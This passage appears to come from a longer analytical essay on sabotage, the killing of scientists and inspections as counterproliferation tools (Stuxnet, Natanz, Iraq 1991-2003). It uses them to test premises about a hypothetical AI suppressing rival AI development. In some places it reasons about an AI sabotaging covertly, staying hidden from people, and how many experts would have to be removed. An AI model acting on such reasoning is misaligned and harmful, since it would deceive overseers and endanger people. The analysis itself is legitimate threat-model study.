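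| Period | Centrifuges enriching | Output per month | Output per centrifuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2009 | 3,936 | about 80 kg | 20 g |
| Early 2010 | 3,772 | about 120 kg | 32 g |
| 2011 | 5,860 | about 150 kg | 26 g |

Output grew by half between the first two rows even though slightly fewer centrifuges were running, so Iran was getting more from each machine. Stuxnet may still have done harm, even though output rose. In June 2009 the plant was enriching with about 4,900 centrifuges, some 1,100 more than in early 2010, and keeping those 1,100 running could have raised output further.

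By a rough calculation, 1,100 centrifuges producing 32 grams a month each would have added about 420 kilograms in a year. Iran was then producing that much every three and a half months. If Stuxnet kept those centrifuges idle for a year, it delayed the growth of the stockpile by about three and a half months.

The delay is much longer only if we assume that without Stuxnet Iran would have started all the other centrifuges it had installed. There were about 4,900 of these in early 2010, and a year of work from them would have equaled nearly 16 months of actual output, which is close to the delay American officials claimed. But Iran had trouble running its centrifuges well even before the attack, and nothing in the IAEA's figures suggests that it was about to start all of them at once.

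### The dispute over the delay

The first estimates of the delay were the highest. The Russian security company Kaspersky Lab thought Stuxnet might have set Iran back by five years or more. American officials later claimed a delay of eighteen months to two years, according to *Stuxnet*, an article in Inquiries Journal. The officials had access to secret intelligence, but they also had an interest in presenting the operation as a success, and they have not published the reasoning behind their figure.

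Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London rejected these claims. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), she calls the evidence of Stuxnet's impact circumstantial and inconclusive and finds the 2009 version neither very effective nor well timed. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, she allows that growth might have been faster without the attack, but says it is "evident that there was no setback during that period". Intelligence agencies replied that Stuxnet had undoubtedly slowed production, according to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013).

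The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute, took a middle position, judging that Stuxnet at best produced "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". Albright's group, which had first estimated the damage, largely agreed. In a February 2011 update quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the group wrote that the attack had delayed the plant's expansion but had not stopped or even delayed the buildup of enriched uranium. In *Iran’s Nuclear Program in 2011*, Albright and Stricker found that Iran had largely recovered by the end of that year.

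The figures support the skeptics, and Lindsay's version more than Barzashka's. Losing 1,000 centrifuges in a few months was a setback, even if the remaining machines made up for it. Iran also needed disproportionately more centrifuges in 2011 than in 2010, and it halted enrichment at Natanz for a time in November 2010 without explaining why. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, raise the possibility that Stuxnet was the reason. This is consistent with a delay of several months. A two-year delay is hard to reconcile with the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

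Stuxnet may have had another purpose, and the number of centrifuges it broke would not show whether it achieved it. Lindsay (2025), in *Age of Deception*, treats cyber operations as a form of "secret statecraft", whose success depends more on politics than on technology. In this reading, the United States used Stuxnet partly to persuade Israel not to start a war. Healey (2026), in *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*, finds this account convincing and notes that Lindsay now thinks it explains more than his earlier treatment of Stuxnet as cyberwarfare. Israel did not bomb Natanz until 2025, but it had other reasons to wait, and nobody can say how much Stuxnet contributed to the delay.

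The claim that Stuxnet also pushed Iran toward negotiations is weaker. The Cato Institute points out that Iran offered to accept intrusive inspections in 2003, when it had only 164 working centrifuges. In 2010, before it knew that Stuxnet existed, Iran agreed to send enriched uranium abroad.

### What exposure cost

Stuxnet infected more than 100,000 computers worldwide. It did little harm to most of them because it was built to act only on particular industrial equipment, but their owners still had to find and remove it. An AI indifferent to this inconvenience would still care about the spread, because each infected computer was another chance of discovery.

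Exposure also left the attackers open to retaliation. While Iran blamed its own engineers, it had nobody to strike back at. After it learned the truth, it launched waves of cyberattacks on American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco, and made hacking capability a priority. Other governments and criminals could also study Stuxnet's code, and Albright and colleagues worried in 2010 that somebody might use a modified version against American power grids.

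The attackers were unlikely to succeed at Natanz with the same method again, since Iran knew what to look for. Barzashka argues that, if Iran wanted a bomb, Stuxnet helped it on balance. The attack made Iran more careful about protecting its plants, and other governments believed the program had suffered a major setback while enrichment continued. Both effects are plausible, but there is no way to weigh them against the broken centrifuges. Better defenses against malicious software did not prevent the next round of sabotage, which used explosives.

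### The explosions of 2020 and 2021

On July 2, 2020, an explosion and fire destroyed about three-fourths of a newly opened plant at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges, according to Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. The plant was a better target than the centrifuges themselves, because Iran had recovered from Stuxnet by installing replacements, which is harder to do without an assembly plant. But Iran responded by starting work on a new assembly hall inside nearby Pickaxe Mountain.

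A second explosion cut the power to Natanz's underground enrichment halls on April 11, 2021. Early reports said that the target was the electricity supply and that the plant was unharmed. Albright told The Intercept (2021) that the aim was probably to destroy centrifuges. Iran could soon restore the power, he said, but a sudden blackout that also disabled the backup supply would wreck some of the machines. Iranian officials later acknowledged damage to centrifuges, but accounts of its extent conflicted, and no published count is as good as the one for Stuxnet.

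Iran blamed Israel, which did not officially claim responsibility. There was little pretense that the incident was an accident, and the head of Iran's atomic energy organization called it nuclear terrorism the same day.

### Sixty percent: response or pretext

Two days after the blackout, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, and it began doing so that week. It had never enriched above 20 percent. President Hassan Rouhani presented the decision as a response to the sabotage.

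This was probably not the whole explanation. In February 2021, seven weeks before the explosion, Ali Khamenei had said that Iran might enrich to 60 percent if the country needed it. Iran had already begun enriching to 20 percent in January, under a law that parliament passed the previous month. Engineers were able to start within days of the announcement, so they had probably been preparing for some time. Iran's official purpose, making isotopes for medicine, would not have required such a sudden start.

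Iran also stood to gain in negotiations. Indirect talks with the United States on reviving the 2015 nuclear deal had opened in Vienna on April 6, and moving closer to weapons grade restored the bargaining power Iran had lost with its centrifuges. The sabotage therefore looks like the trigger for a step that Iran's leaders had already considered, and it probably led them to take it sooner. Without records of their discussions, it is impossible to know whether or when they would have taken it anyway.

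The consequences were serious even if the attack only affected the timing. Iran made its first 60 percent uranium in a small above-ground plant with more advanced centrifuges, so the damage in the underground halls did not prevent it. Iran began a stockpile there, which inspectors lost track of after the 2025 bombing. A saboteur who destroys centrifuges can lose more than he gains if the target uses the remaining ones to enrich uranium to a higher level.

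### How long concealment lasts

Stuxnet, in its various versions, went undetected for nearly three years. Iran took about seven weeks to publicly call the July 2020 explosion sabotage, but only hours to do so after the explosion in April 2021. The comparison with Stuxnet is not entirely fair, because an explosion is harder to disguise than damage that looks like ordinary wear. But Iran had also learned to suspect its enemies first. An engineer who has once traced a run of failures to a saboteur will suspect sabotage the next time, even when the cause is only a faulty part.

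The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues, in Aanonsen's summary, that anyone planning a cyber operation has to trade speed, intensity, control and secrecy against one another, and that the result is usually too slow, too weak or too unreliable to matter much. Jason Healey accepts that these trade-offs exist but thinks Maschmeyer underrates the combined effect of repeated operations against many targets. Natanz provides some support for both views. No single act of sabotage there caused more than a limited delay, but the attackers kept finding new ways in for more than a decade.

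Each repeated act of sabotage needs a new method, and each method has to stay hidden long enough to work. An operation with a 30 percent chance of exposure each year has only about a one in six chance of staying hidden for five years. An AI with better hacking skills than any intelligence service might greatly reduce that yearly risk, but it would have to stay hidden for as long as people were able to build a rival. If they discovered even one operation, they would know that something had caused their failures and was trying to stop them.

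This makes sabotage a poor substitute for lasting control, though an attacker whose sabotage is exposed still has other means. Israel attacked Iran openly after its covert methods had stopped holding Iran back. By then, sabotage had destroyed centrifuges and delayed Iran's nuclear program without a reported death.

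## Killing scientists

Iran recovered from Stuxnet because its engineers knew how to build and run more centrifuges. An attacker can also target the engineers. Israel has done this on and off for more than sixty years, and in June 2025 it killed at least eleven scientists linked to Iranian weapons research.

### What documents do not carry

Some of what a bomb designer knows is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and in person because documents don't fully capture it. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that weapons design depends so heavily on this knowledge that the world could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. Designers use computer simulations that only approximate an explosion, so they have to judge when to trust the results. They learned to do this by working with older designers and comparing predictions with real tests.

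If the work stopped for a generation, nobody would have that judgment any more. A later team would still have the textbooks and blueprints, but its work "would have some of the characteristics of reinvention rather than simply copying", according to a passage quoted in Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* makes the same case against the common belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb.

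Part of their evidence was that later programs were slow even with help. The Soviet Union had detailed descriptions of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but didn't test a copy until four years after Hiroshima. Britain's team included people who had worked at Los Alamos, and it took more than five years. But both countries spent much of that time waiting for plutonium, so a lack of skill explains only part of the delay.

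In the 2000s the United States needed more Fogbank, a classified warhead material, and found that it no longer knew how to make more. The government had kept few records of the process in the 1980s, and most of the people who had made the material had left. Engineers took years and spent tens of millions of dollars to recover the process.

The Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, however, suggests that newcomers can work out bomb design for themselves. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one using only unclassified information, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. They had a credible design within three years, but nobody built it, so the experiment did not test the practical skills of shaping explosives or machining metal. Newcomers can probably replace a theorist faster than they can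 replace someone who has spent years setting off explosive charges and measuring the results.

Killing experts should therefore work best against a small program in which a few people hold the practical skills. Iran tried to avoid depending on so few people. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* quotes records of meetings in 2003, when Iran was scaling down the Amad Plan, its organized effort to build a bomb. The physicist Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi told colleagues that staff numbers would not fall, and he wanted everything they had done documented. Masoud Alimohammadi warned against losing "quality staff". They moved some of the research into universities, where it looked innocent and trained people the secret program could recruit later. Alimohammadi died in a bombing in 2010, and Israel killed Tehranchi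 in 2025.

### German engineers in Egypt, 1962 and 1963

Israel's first large campaign of this kind targeted a program that depended on foreigners. In July 1962 Egypt tested rockets that German engineers had designed for it, some of them veterans of the Nazi rocket program. Otto Joklik, an Austrian who had been involved in the project, said Egypt planned to load the rockets with radioactive waste. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, responded with threats, letter bombs and kidnapping.

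Heinz Krug, whose company supplied the project, disappeared in Munich that September. In November a parcel bomb maimed the secretary of one of the leading engineers, and another killed five Egyptians at the rocket factory. None of the leading German designers died. In March 1963 Swiss police arrested an Israeli agent and Joklik, who had by then changed sides, for threatening an engineer's daughter. The campaign was now endangering Israel's relations with West Germany, and Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion demanded that the Mossad's chief, Isser Harel, resign.

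Most of the Germans left after the bombing had stopped. Israel had pressed the West German government to bring them home, and some of them got job offers in West Germany. Egypt never developed a reliable guidance system for its rockets.

Job offers and diplomacy may have done more than the bombs, although fear probably made the offers more attractive. The engineers were also unusually easy to persuade to leave. They were working in Egypt for pay, their skills were in demand elsewhere, and their own government wanted them back. Few of these conditions would hold for an Iranian physicist in Tehran.

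### Yahya al-Mashad and Iraq, 1980

In June 1980 hotel staff in Paris found Yahya al-Mashad, an Egyptian nuclear engineer who worked for Iraq, beaten to death. He was in France on business connected with the Osirak reactor. Suspicion fell on the Mossad, but nobody stood trial.

That year, the Mossad also allegedly bombed the home and firm of the Italian engineer Mario Fiorelli as a warning to other Europeans. Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, by the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, describes the attack.

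Al-Mashad's death had no visible effect on the reactor's schedule, and Israel bombed the reactor a year later. Iraq's program then reportedly grew from 400 scientists to 7,000. Saddam Hussein kept the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar in detention until 1981, which may have harmed the program more than the Mossad did, but Saddam could release Jafar when he wanted him.

### Iran from 2010 to 2020

*Iran Citation*, a set of working notes for a University of Virginia project, lists four Iranian scientists killed in Tehran between January 2010 and January 2012. Bombs killed Alimohammadi, Majid Shahriari and Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, and gunmen on motorcycles shot Darioush Rezaeinejad. Most accounts blame Israel, which did not claim responsibility. A fifth target, the nuclear physicist Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, survived a car bomb on the day Shahriari died. Iran made him head of its atomic energy organization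 in 2011.

Other counts differ, partly because the causes of some deaths are disputed. Al Majalla gives five deaths for the same period, and Jordan and Whitlark count ten from 2007 to early 2025. Some reports say that gas or radiation killed Ardeshir Hosseinpour, a specialist in electromagnetism who died in 2007, but accounts conflict.

Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium kept growing throughout, so the killings did not stop enrichment. But the size of the stock is a poor test of the killings' effect, because several victims worked on physics more relevant to designing a bomb than to enriching uranium. Iran was not trying to finish a bomb in those years, and outsiders had no schedule to measure a delay against.

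The next victim, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, was far more senior. He had led the Amad Plan and the organizations that followed it. On November 27, 2020, attackers killed him with a remote-controlled machine gun. Four days later Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20 percent and install more advanced centrifuges. It also required the government to end inspectors' extra access unless other countries eased sanctions within two months. Iran started the enrichment within weeks and cut back the inspections in February 2021.

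The bill was already before parliament when Fakhrizadeh died, and Iran had been moving past the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal since 2019. President Hassan Rouhani's government opposed the bill, and the killing probably helped its supporters overcome that opposition and pass it sooner. The killing removed an experienced manager, but afterward Iran had more highly enriched uranium and inspectors could see less of the program.

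### The killings of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel combined killing scientists with an air campaign and took responsibility. It had chosen ten senior scientists as targets by November 2024 and tracked their addresses and routines, according to Al Majalla. The scientists apparently thought they were safe at home, because earlier attacks had come while scientists were driving. On the first night Israel killed nine of them at the same time so that none could warn the others, and it killed the tenth within hours.

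The Israeli military (IDF 2025) announced nine deaths the next day and later published a list of eleven. Other totals are higher because they include people Israel did not name.

| Source | Whom the count includes | Deaths in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IDF, first announcement | Senior scientists and experts killed in the opening strikes | 9 |
| IDF, later list | Senior scientists killed during the war | 11 |
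| Jordan and Whitlark | Nuclear scientists reported killed by June 24 | At least 14 |
| Institute for Science and International Security | The eleven on the IDF list and eight named by Iranian media | 19 |

The Institute found no evidence linking the extra eight to Iran's weapons organizations. One was an antenna specialist and another was the wife of a man on Israel's list. A young AI researcher, Majid Tajan Jari, died after an explosion in a building across from his home and may not have been a target. Reports conflict about who one of the eight was. An Iranian government letter describes a 33-year-old AI specialist, but the Institute found a scholar of international relations with a similar name.

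Many relatives and neighbors also died. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths in war, cites a local official who said the strike on the weapons scientist Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber killed nine people and injured 33.

There is no comparable list for the 2026 war. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said on March 12 that Israel had killed a senior nuclear scientist, and later spoke of "two more", according to Defense Mirror's *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days*. The same article lists Seddighi Saber as killed in recent months, although he died the previous June. *National Elites Day* (2026), from Iran's state-run Press TV, honors scientists and academics killed in both wars. By Israel's count, at least three scientists were killed in the 2026 war. That brings the number of Iranian scientists killed since 2010 to between about 20 and 30, depending on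 how many of the disputed cases one includes.

### How much skill Iran lost

The eleven scientists on Israel's list had an average age of 60. Six were experts in explosives or in setting them off at many points at once, and four in the neutron initiators that start a bomb's chain reaction. Nine had worked on the Amad Plan, Iran's organized bomb program, which ended in 2003. Their experience is the best reason to think the killings mattered, because younger scientists had fewer chances to learn from experiments on weapon components. By MacKenzie and Spinardi's reasoning, a program is most vulnerable when the people with practical experience are old and their successors have only read about the work.

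Secrecy may have made the loss worse. The Institute argues that, in a program so tightly guarded against leaks, only a few people probably knew the latest results and how the parts fitted together. Israel also bombed a building in Tehran that held a copy of the program's archive, the archive that Israeli agents had raided in 2018.

Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, distinguished knowing physics from knowing how to put a warhead on a missile. "These people had the know-how of doing it," he said of the dead scientists in Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack*. He claimed that their deaths had set Iran back by a number of years. Al Majalla also puts the loss at years, but not at the complete break between generations that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind.

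One Iranian official said that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead. But the president of Shahid Beheshti University, where five of the eleven had been professors, said that the loss had left a gap that would take time to fill. His statement is more believable, since he admitted damage that his government had reason to deny.

Abbasi-Davani, who was among the dead, had said two months earlier that Iran's nuclear knowledge was spread among universities and research centers across the country. This was true of general nuclear science, and Jordan and Whitlark suggest that thousands more scientists may be working in Iran. It was probably less true of weapons design. Iran also had outside help. Al Majalla reports that scientists connected to its weapons research secretly visited Russian military institutes at least twice in 2024, looking for laser technology that would help them check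 a bomb design without a nuclear test.

Nobody has shown how many months or years the loss of these experts would delay an Iranian bomb. It could cause a delay only if Iran tried to build one, and there is no public evidence that Iran has tried since the experts were killed.

### Fear and anger

Killings also frighten the scientists who are left. After the attacks of November 2010, Dacey (2010), in *Fear rises among Iranian physicists*, described academics in a state of "critical fear". In 2025 Israel tried to spread this fear by threatening a much larger group of scientists over social media with death if they worked on nuclear weapons, and by offering rewards to informants. A recruit to a secret program would have to worry about being killed and about which colleague might betray him.

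Killing scientists scares others away from weapons work only if they are free to refuse it, and refusing Iran's Revolutionary Guards may also be dangerous. To protect surviving scientists, the government moved them and their families to guarded villas in Tehran and on the northern coast, and found replacements for those who taught. The move also separates them from their students, which slows the passing on of tacit knowledge.

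Killing scientists can also provoke anger that helps the program. Jordan and Whitlark warn that governments can turn dead scientists into martyrs to build support for it. Iran has put the wrecked cars of four killed scientists on display at a museum in Tehran. The display is evidence that the government thought the killings were useful as propaganda, but it does not show that anyone changed careers because of them. Jordan and Whitlark give no figures on recruitment.

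The best-documented backlash was political. Fakhrizadeh's death helped a law pass within days, while any change in what students chose to study would take years to affect a weapons program. Tobey (2012), in *Nuclear Scientists as Assassination Targets*, thought such killings would likely bring modest gains, at most a delay, and warned that they could invite retaliation and make diplomacy and monitoring harder. Events after 2020 fit that warning fairly well.

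### The attempts to measure the effect

Jordan and Whitlark have collected nearly 100 cases from 1944 to 2025 in which a state targeted scientists. They conclude that the method is unlikely to destroy a program by itself and could increase a government's desire for the bomb. But the cases include captures, threats and injuries as well as deaths, and they involve only nine national programs, so the sample for judging whether targeting scientists stops a program is closer to nine than to 100. Governments also tended to target scientists while using sanctions, sabotage or bombs against the same program, which makes the effect of each hard to isolate.

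Historians disagree about how common the practice is. *Assassination as Non-Proliferation* (Wellerstein, January 2012) called killing scientists a fairly novel policy. Jordan and Whitlark's data also include captures and threats, which probably explains much of the difference.

*Disrupting Nuclear Science*, a February 2026 white paper from the UVA National Security Data and Policy Institute, examines what Iranian academics published in the five years before and the five years after an attack. It compares the victim's field with other fields at the same university. If the number of papers grew more slowly in the victim's field, the attack might explain the difference.

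The attacks of November 29, 2010, targeted two scientists at Shahid Beheshti University, but only one, Shahriari, died. *Generate Plots*, draft notes for the project, proposes using this accident as a natural experiment to separate the effect of lost knowledge from the effect of fear. The comparison is limited because it involves only two men, whose fields overlapped heavily. The survivor's colleagues also knew that Shahriari had died, so they too had reason to be afraid.

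Only four targeted scientists had published enough, and early enough, for the researchers to analyze. The database they used sorts papers into subjects automatically, and it lists work on nail diseases and archaeology under Abbasi-Davani, a nuclear physicist. Even with perfect data, a fall in publications could mean that scientists had died or become too afraid to continue, which would be a success for the attacker, or that they had moved into secret weapons work and stopped publishing, which would be a disaster.

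### From a few experts to many

The argument for killing more people is that a program loses a skill it needs only if everyone who has that skill dies. If *n* people have it and the attacker has an independent chance *q* of killing each one, the chance of killing them all is *q*ⁿ. When *q* is 90 percent, the attacker has a 90 percent chance of removing a skill that one person has, a 59 percent chance if five people have it, and a 12 percent chance if 20 do. To have an even chance of killing all 20, the attacker would need a 97 percent chance of killing each, and would have to know who they all were.

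A few killings rarely stop a mature program, so an attacker determined to succeed by this method alone will keep adding targets. The attacker would start with the senior designers, then move on to their deputies and the professors who could train new ones. An analyst quoted in *Iran Citation* asked, "Where do you stop?", and wondered whether physics students would be next. This escalation is the closest the record of counterproliferation comes to supporting premise 3.

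Even so, the people an attacker would have to kill are far fewer than a whole population. Killing 10,000 specialists in Iran would be an atrocity without precedent in the history of counterproliferation, but they would be about one in 9,000 Iranians. The number for AI would depend on how many people have the relevant skills and how quickly others could learn them. A weapons program also needs more than people. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money, and institutions that can manage a large construction project, alongside physicists and chemists. An attacker who can deny a program any one of these has less reason to kill everyone who understands the physics.

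Governments can also keep experts out of weapons programs without killing them. In 1945 the Allies held ten leading German nuclear scientists, including Werner Heisenberg, in an English country house for six months and secretly recorded their conversations. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, Europe, Japan and Russia set up a center in Moscow that paid tens of thousands of former weapons scientists to do civilian research. *Generate Plots* mentions an American effort since about 2005 to draw promising Iranian physicists to the United States before they became prominent.

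These methods can also fail. Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons expert, lived in Iran from 1996 to 2002 and, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, helped with explosives work there. Some people will refuse any offer, and a detained expert may return to the program, as Jafar did. To be certain, an attacker would have to hold or watch the experts for as long as they could work and keep them from training anyone else.

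That is still a much smaller task than killing a population, and if MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, its effects could last. They argue that the skill disappears even without killings when a generation of designers retires before teaching anyone.

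## Inspections and agreed limits

Keeping experts away from weapons work without killing them requires watching them for years. UN inspectors did this in Iraq after 1991. They also questioned scientists, searched buildings, measured uranium, blew up factories and stayed to check that nobody rebuilt them. Inspectors can find out what a factory was for and where the next one is, which an air strike can't do.

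Iraq is the best case for comparing bombing with inspections. The United States and its allies bombed Iraq's weapons programs in 1991, and inspectors then found what the bombs had missed.

### What the bombing of 1991 missed

In January 1991 an American-led coalition went to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. One aim of the 43-day air campaign was to eliminate Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Damage reports listed 16 of the 21 known weapons sites as destroyed, the highest rate for any type of target.

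The reports covered only the sites the coalition knew about. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), an evaluation by the U.S. Congress's auditors, found that the bombing damaged three nuclear facilities, fewer than 15 percent of those inspectors later identified, and described the nuclear program as "virtually intact". Large stocks of chemical weapons also survived. In April 1991 Iraq admitted having 10,000 nerve gas warheads and 1,000 tons of nerve and mustard gas, and it later admitted to 150,000 chemical munitions.

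The Los Angeles Times article *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991) quotes a Pentagon spokesman saying that aircraft never attacked a nuclear site called Furat because planners took it for a general industrial plant. During the bombing, Iraq also moved enriched uranium to pits in the countryside, according to a 1992 article in the IAEA's bulletin. The coalition had similar trouble with mobile missile launchers. Controllers directed aircraft to a launch area 42 times, but the crews released weapons only eight times, and nobody has confirmed that they destroyed any launchers.

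Iraq's nuclear specialists also survived the war almost unharmed. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reports estimates that the program employed 10,000 or more scientists, technicians and other workers. If that is roughly right, the disputed figure of 7,000 scientists may be close.

The bombing did more for disarmament indirectly than directly. GAO notes that it helped win the war and that defeat led Saddam Hussein to accept inspectors.

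### How inspectors dismantled the nuclear program

The Security Council's cease-fire resolution required Iraq to declare its weapons programs and let inspectors destroy them. The IAEA took on the nuclear program, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), took on chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The Council gave the IAEA 45 days to carry out the destruction after its plan was approved. The agency began with three professionals, and the work took almost three years.

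Iraq first declared that it had nothing relevant. When the IAEA objected, Iraq listed its known civilian facilities and left out every site it had built for the secret program. In the second round of inspections, Iraqi officials kept the team out of an army barracks where they were hiding enrichment equipment that other governments had spotted in aerial or satellite images. After the IAEA's director general visited to protest, Iraq admitted in July 1991 to several enrichment projects but insisted they were peaceful.

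The proof came that September, when inspectors arrived unannounced at a building in central Baghdad and found metal trunks full of technical reports. Iraqi officials seized the papers and returned them hours later with some missing. By then several inspectors had hidden documents on themselves, including a progress report that identified a site called Al Atheer as the center for developing and producing nuclear weapons. Dillon and Baute, who led the inspection team at different times, write in *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq* that the trunks contained about 1,300 of the program's 1,574 technical reports.

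Inspectors then supervised the destruction of about 2,500 pieces of equipment, more than 500 metric tons of special aluminum alloys, and about 80 tons of high-strength steel that Iraq had bought for centrifuges. They demolished the key buildings that the bombing had left standing. The last of Iraq's weapons-usable uranium left for Russia in February 1994. According to a later article in the IAEA's bulletin, the agency had carried out about 500 site inspections by October 1997, using a little over 5,000 person-days, or roughly a year's work for 20 people.

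When the war interrupted the program, Iraq had one electromagnetic enrichment plant nearly complete and another under construction. Together they would have made enough highly enriched uranium for about one bomb a year, or more than three times as much if Iraq had been able to feed them slightly enriched uranium. A January 2003 IAEA report, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *UNMOVIC/IAEA Report to UN Security Council*, describes Iraq as at or close to success with this method. There was no sign that Iraq had itself made more than a few grams of weapons-usable material.

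The IAEA inspected Iraq throughout the 1980s without finding any of its secret nuclear work. Baute (2004) explains in *Timeline Iraq* that inspectors at the time checked only what governments declared. Iraq did much of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a research center the inspectors visited. After 1991, inspectors could go anywhere, and foreign intelligence agencies told them where to look. They also learned to wipe surfaces and analyze the dust for traces of uranium.

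### The biological program hidden until 1995

Iraq hid its biological weapons program for longer. UNSCOM found no conclusive proof of it for four years, although its inspectors had visited Al Hakam, the main production plant. Iraq said the plant made animal feed, and the bombing had missed it too. Suppliers' records then showed that Iraq had imported tons of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. In mid-1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced large quantities of anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin before the war. Inspectors had Al Hakam demolished the following year.

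In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq expected him to talk and hurried to disclose more before he did. Officials led inspectors to a large cache of documents on his chicken farm and blamed him for hiding it. From the documents, the IAEA learned how far Iraq had got with bomb design and where it had developed centrifuges. According to Dillon and Baute, Kamel added little about the nuclear program when they met him.

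The four-year delay could have happened even with competent inspectors. If inspectors have a one in four chance of finding a hidden plant in any given year, their chance of finding it is 68 percent within four years and 90 percent within eight. An air campaign can hit only the targets known at the time, while inspectors who stay get another chance every year. But a government could use a biological weapon long before inspectors found the plant.

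### The strikes of 1998

Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM in 1998. The inspectors left on December 16, just before the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes intended to reduce Iraq's ability to make weapons of mass destruction. Fuhrmann finds that only one target, a plant with machine tools that Iraq could have used to make centrifuges, appears to have been relevant to the nuclear program.

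The strikes had little else to hit, since the IAEA had already concluded that Iraq had no remaining physical capability to make useful amounts of weapons-grade material. An earlier American missile attack, in January 1993, had damaged an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah. Fuhrmann credits it with significantly curtailing Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment, but inspectors had finished destroying most of the program's known equipment two months before the attack.

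The 1998 strikes had a much larger effect on what outsiders knew. For almost four years, Iraq allowed the IAEA back only for a yearly check on uranium the agency had already sealed. Baute writes that satellite images were far from enough to show whether Iraq was doing nuclear work, and that people took speculation and defectors' stories at face value because nobody could check them. The IAEA has been in a similar position in Iran since June 2025.

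### The invasion of 2003

In 2002 President George W. Bush's administration accused Iraq of rebuilding its weapons programs and began preparing for war. Under this pressure, Iraq let inspectors return in November. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) describes 237 nuclear inspections at 148 locations by mid-March, most of them without notice. Inspectors got immediate access to every site they asked for, including presidential compounds and private homes. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, carried out more than 550 inspections of its own by the end of February, according to a UN report carried by Scoop.

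These inspections also tested specific accusations. The United States believed Iraq had tried to buy aluminum tubes for centrifuges. The IAEA examined design records, purchase orders and committee minutes, and concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. Documents describing a uranium deal with Niger turned out to be forgeries. Fewer than a third of Iraq's former centrifuge staff still worked for the company that succeeded their group, and much of the country's industry had decayed.

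On March 7, 2003, IAEA director general Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that his inspectors had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear program, according to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. He did not claim certainty, and the agency had not finished its review. A United Nations record of the meeting shows that Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, said the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, not years.

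The invasion began on March 19, and Saddam's government fell three weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterward, judged that Iraq had done no work on nuclear weapon design since 1991. Its head, Charles Duelfer, told the U.S. Senate that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991, RFE/RL reported. American teams found only small quantities of actual weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). But Duelfer concluded that Saddam still wanted such weapons, according to PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Report Shows Saddam Had No WMD* (2004).

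Iraq was partly responsible for the doubts. In the summer of 1991 it had secretly destroyed equipment and documents, and afterward it could not prove what it had destroyed. Inspectors had to dig in the desert to count the remains. Kelley (2023) draws on his own inspections in Iraq and elsewhere in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, and his first lesson is that nobody should destroy evidence before a thorough analysis.

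Estimates of deaths from the war range from just over 100,000 to more than 600,000, partly because they cover different periods and count different things. Iraq Body Count, which relies mainly on press and official reports, documented just over 100,000 violent civilian deaths by the end of 2011. A household survey by the Iraqi government and the World Health Organization estimated 151,000 violent deaths by June 2006. A survey published in *The Lancet* estimated about 600,000 violent deaths over almost the same period, but other researchers have strongly criticized its sampling. A survey published in 2013 estimated about half a million deaths from all war-related causes by mid-2011. About 4,500 American service members also died.

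Insurgents and militias killed many of these people, and the American government had other reasons for invading besides weapons. But the nuclear program it set out to remove had ended 12 years earlier, and a few more months of inspections would have made this much harder to deny.

### What sanctions did to Iraqi civilians

The UN imposed a nearly complete trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990, and after the Gulf War kept most of it in place to make Iraq disarm. Iraq could not freely sell oil, its main source of income, but from the end of 1996 it could sell some under UN supervision to pay for food and medicine.

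The best-known estimate of the harm to civilians comes from a 1999 survey by UNICEF, the UN children's agency. It found that in central and southern Iraq, deaths before the age of five had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. UNICEF calculated that half a million fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s.

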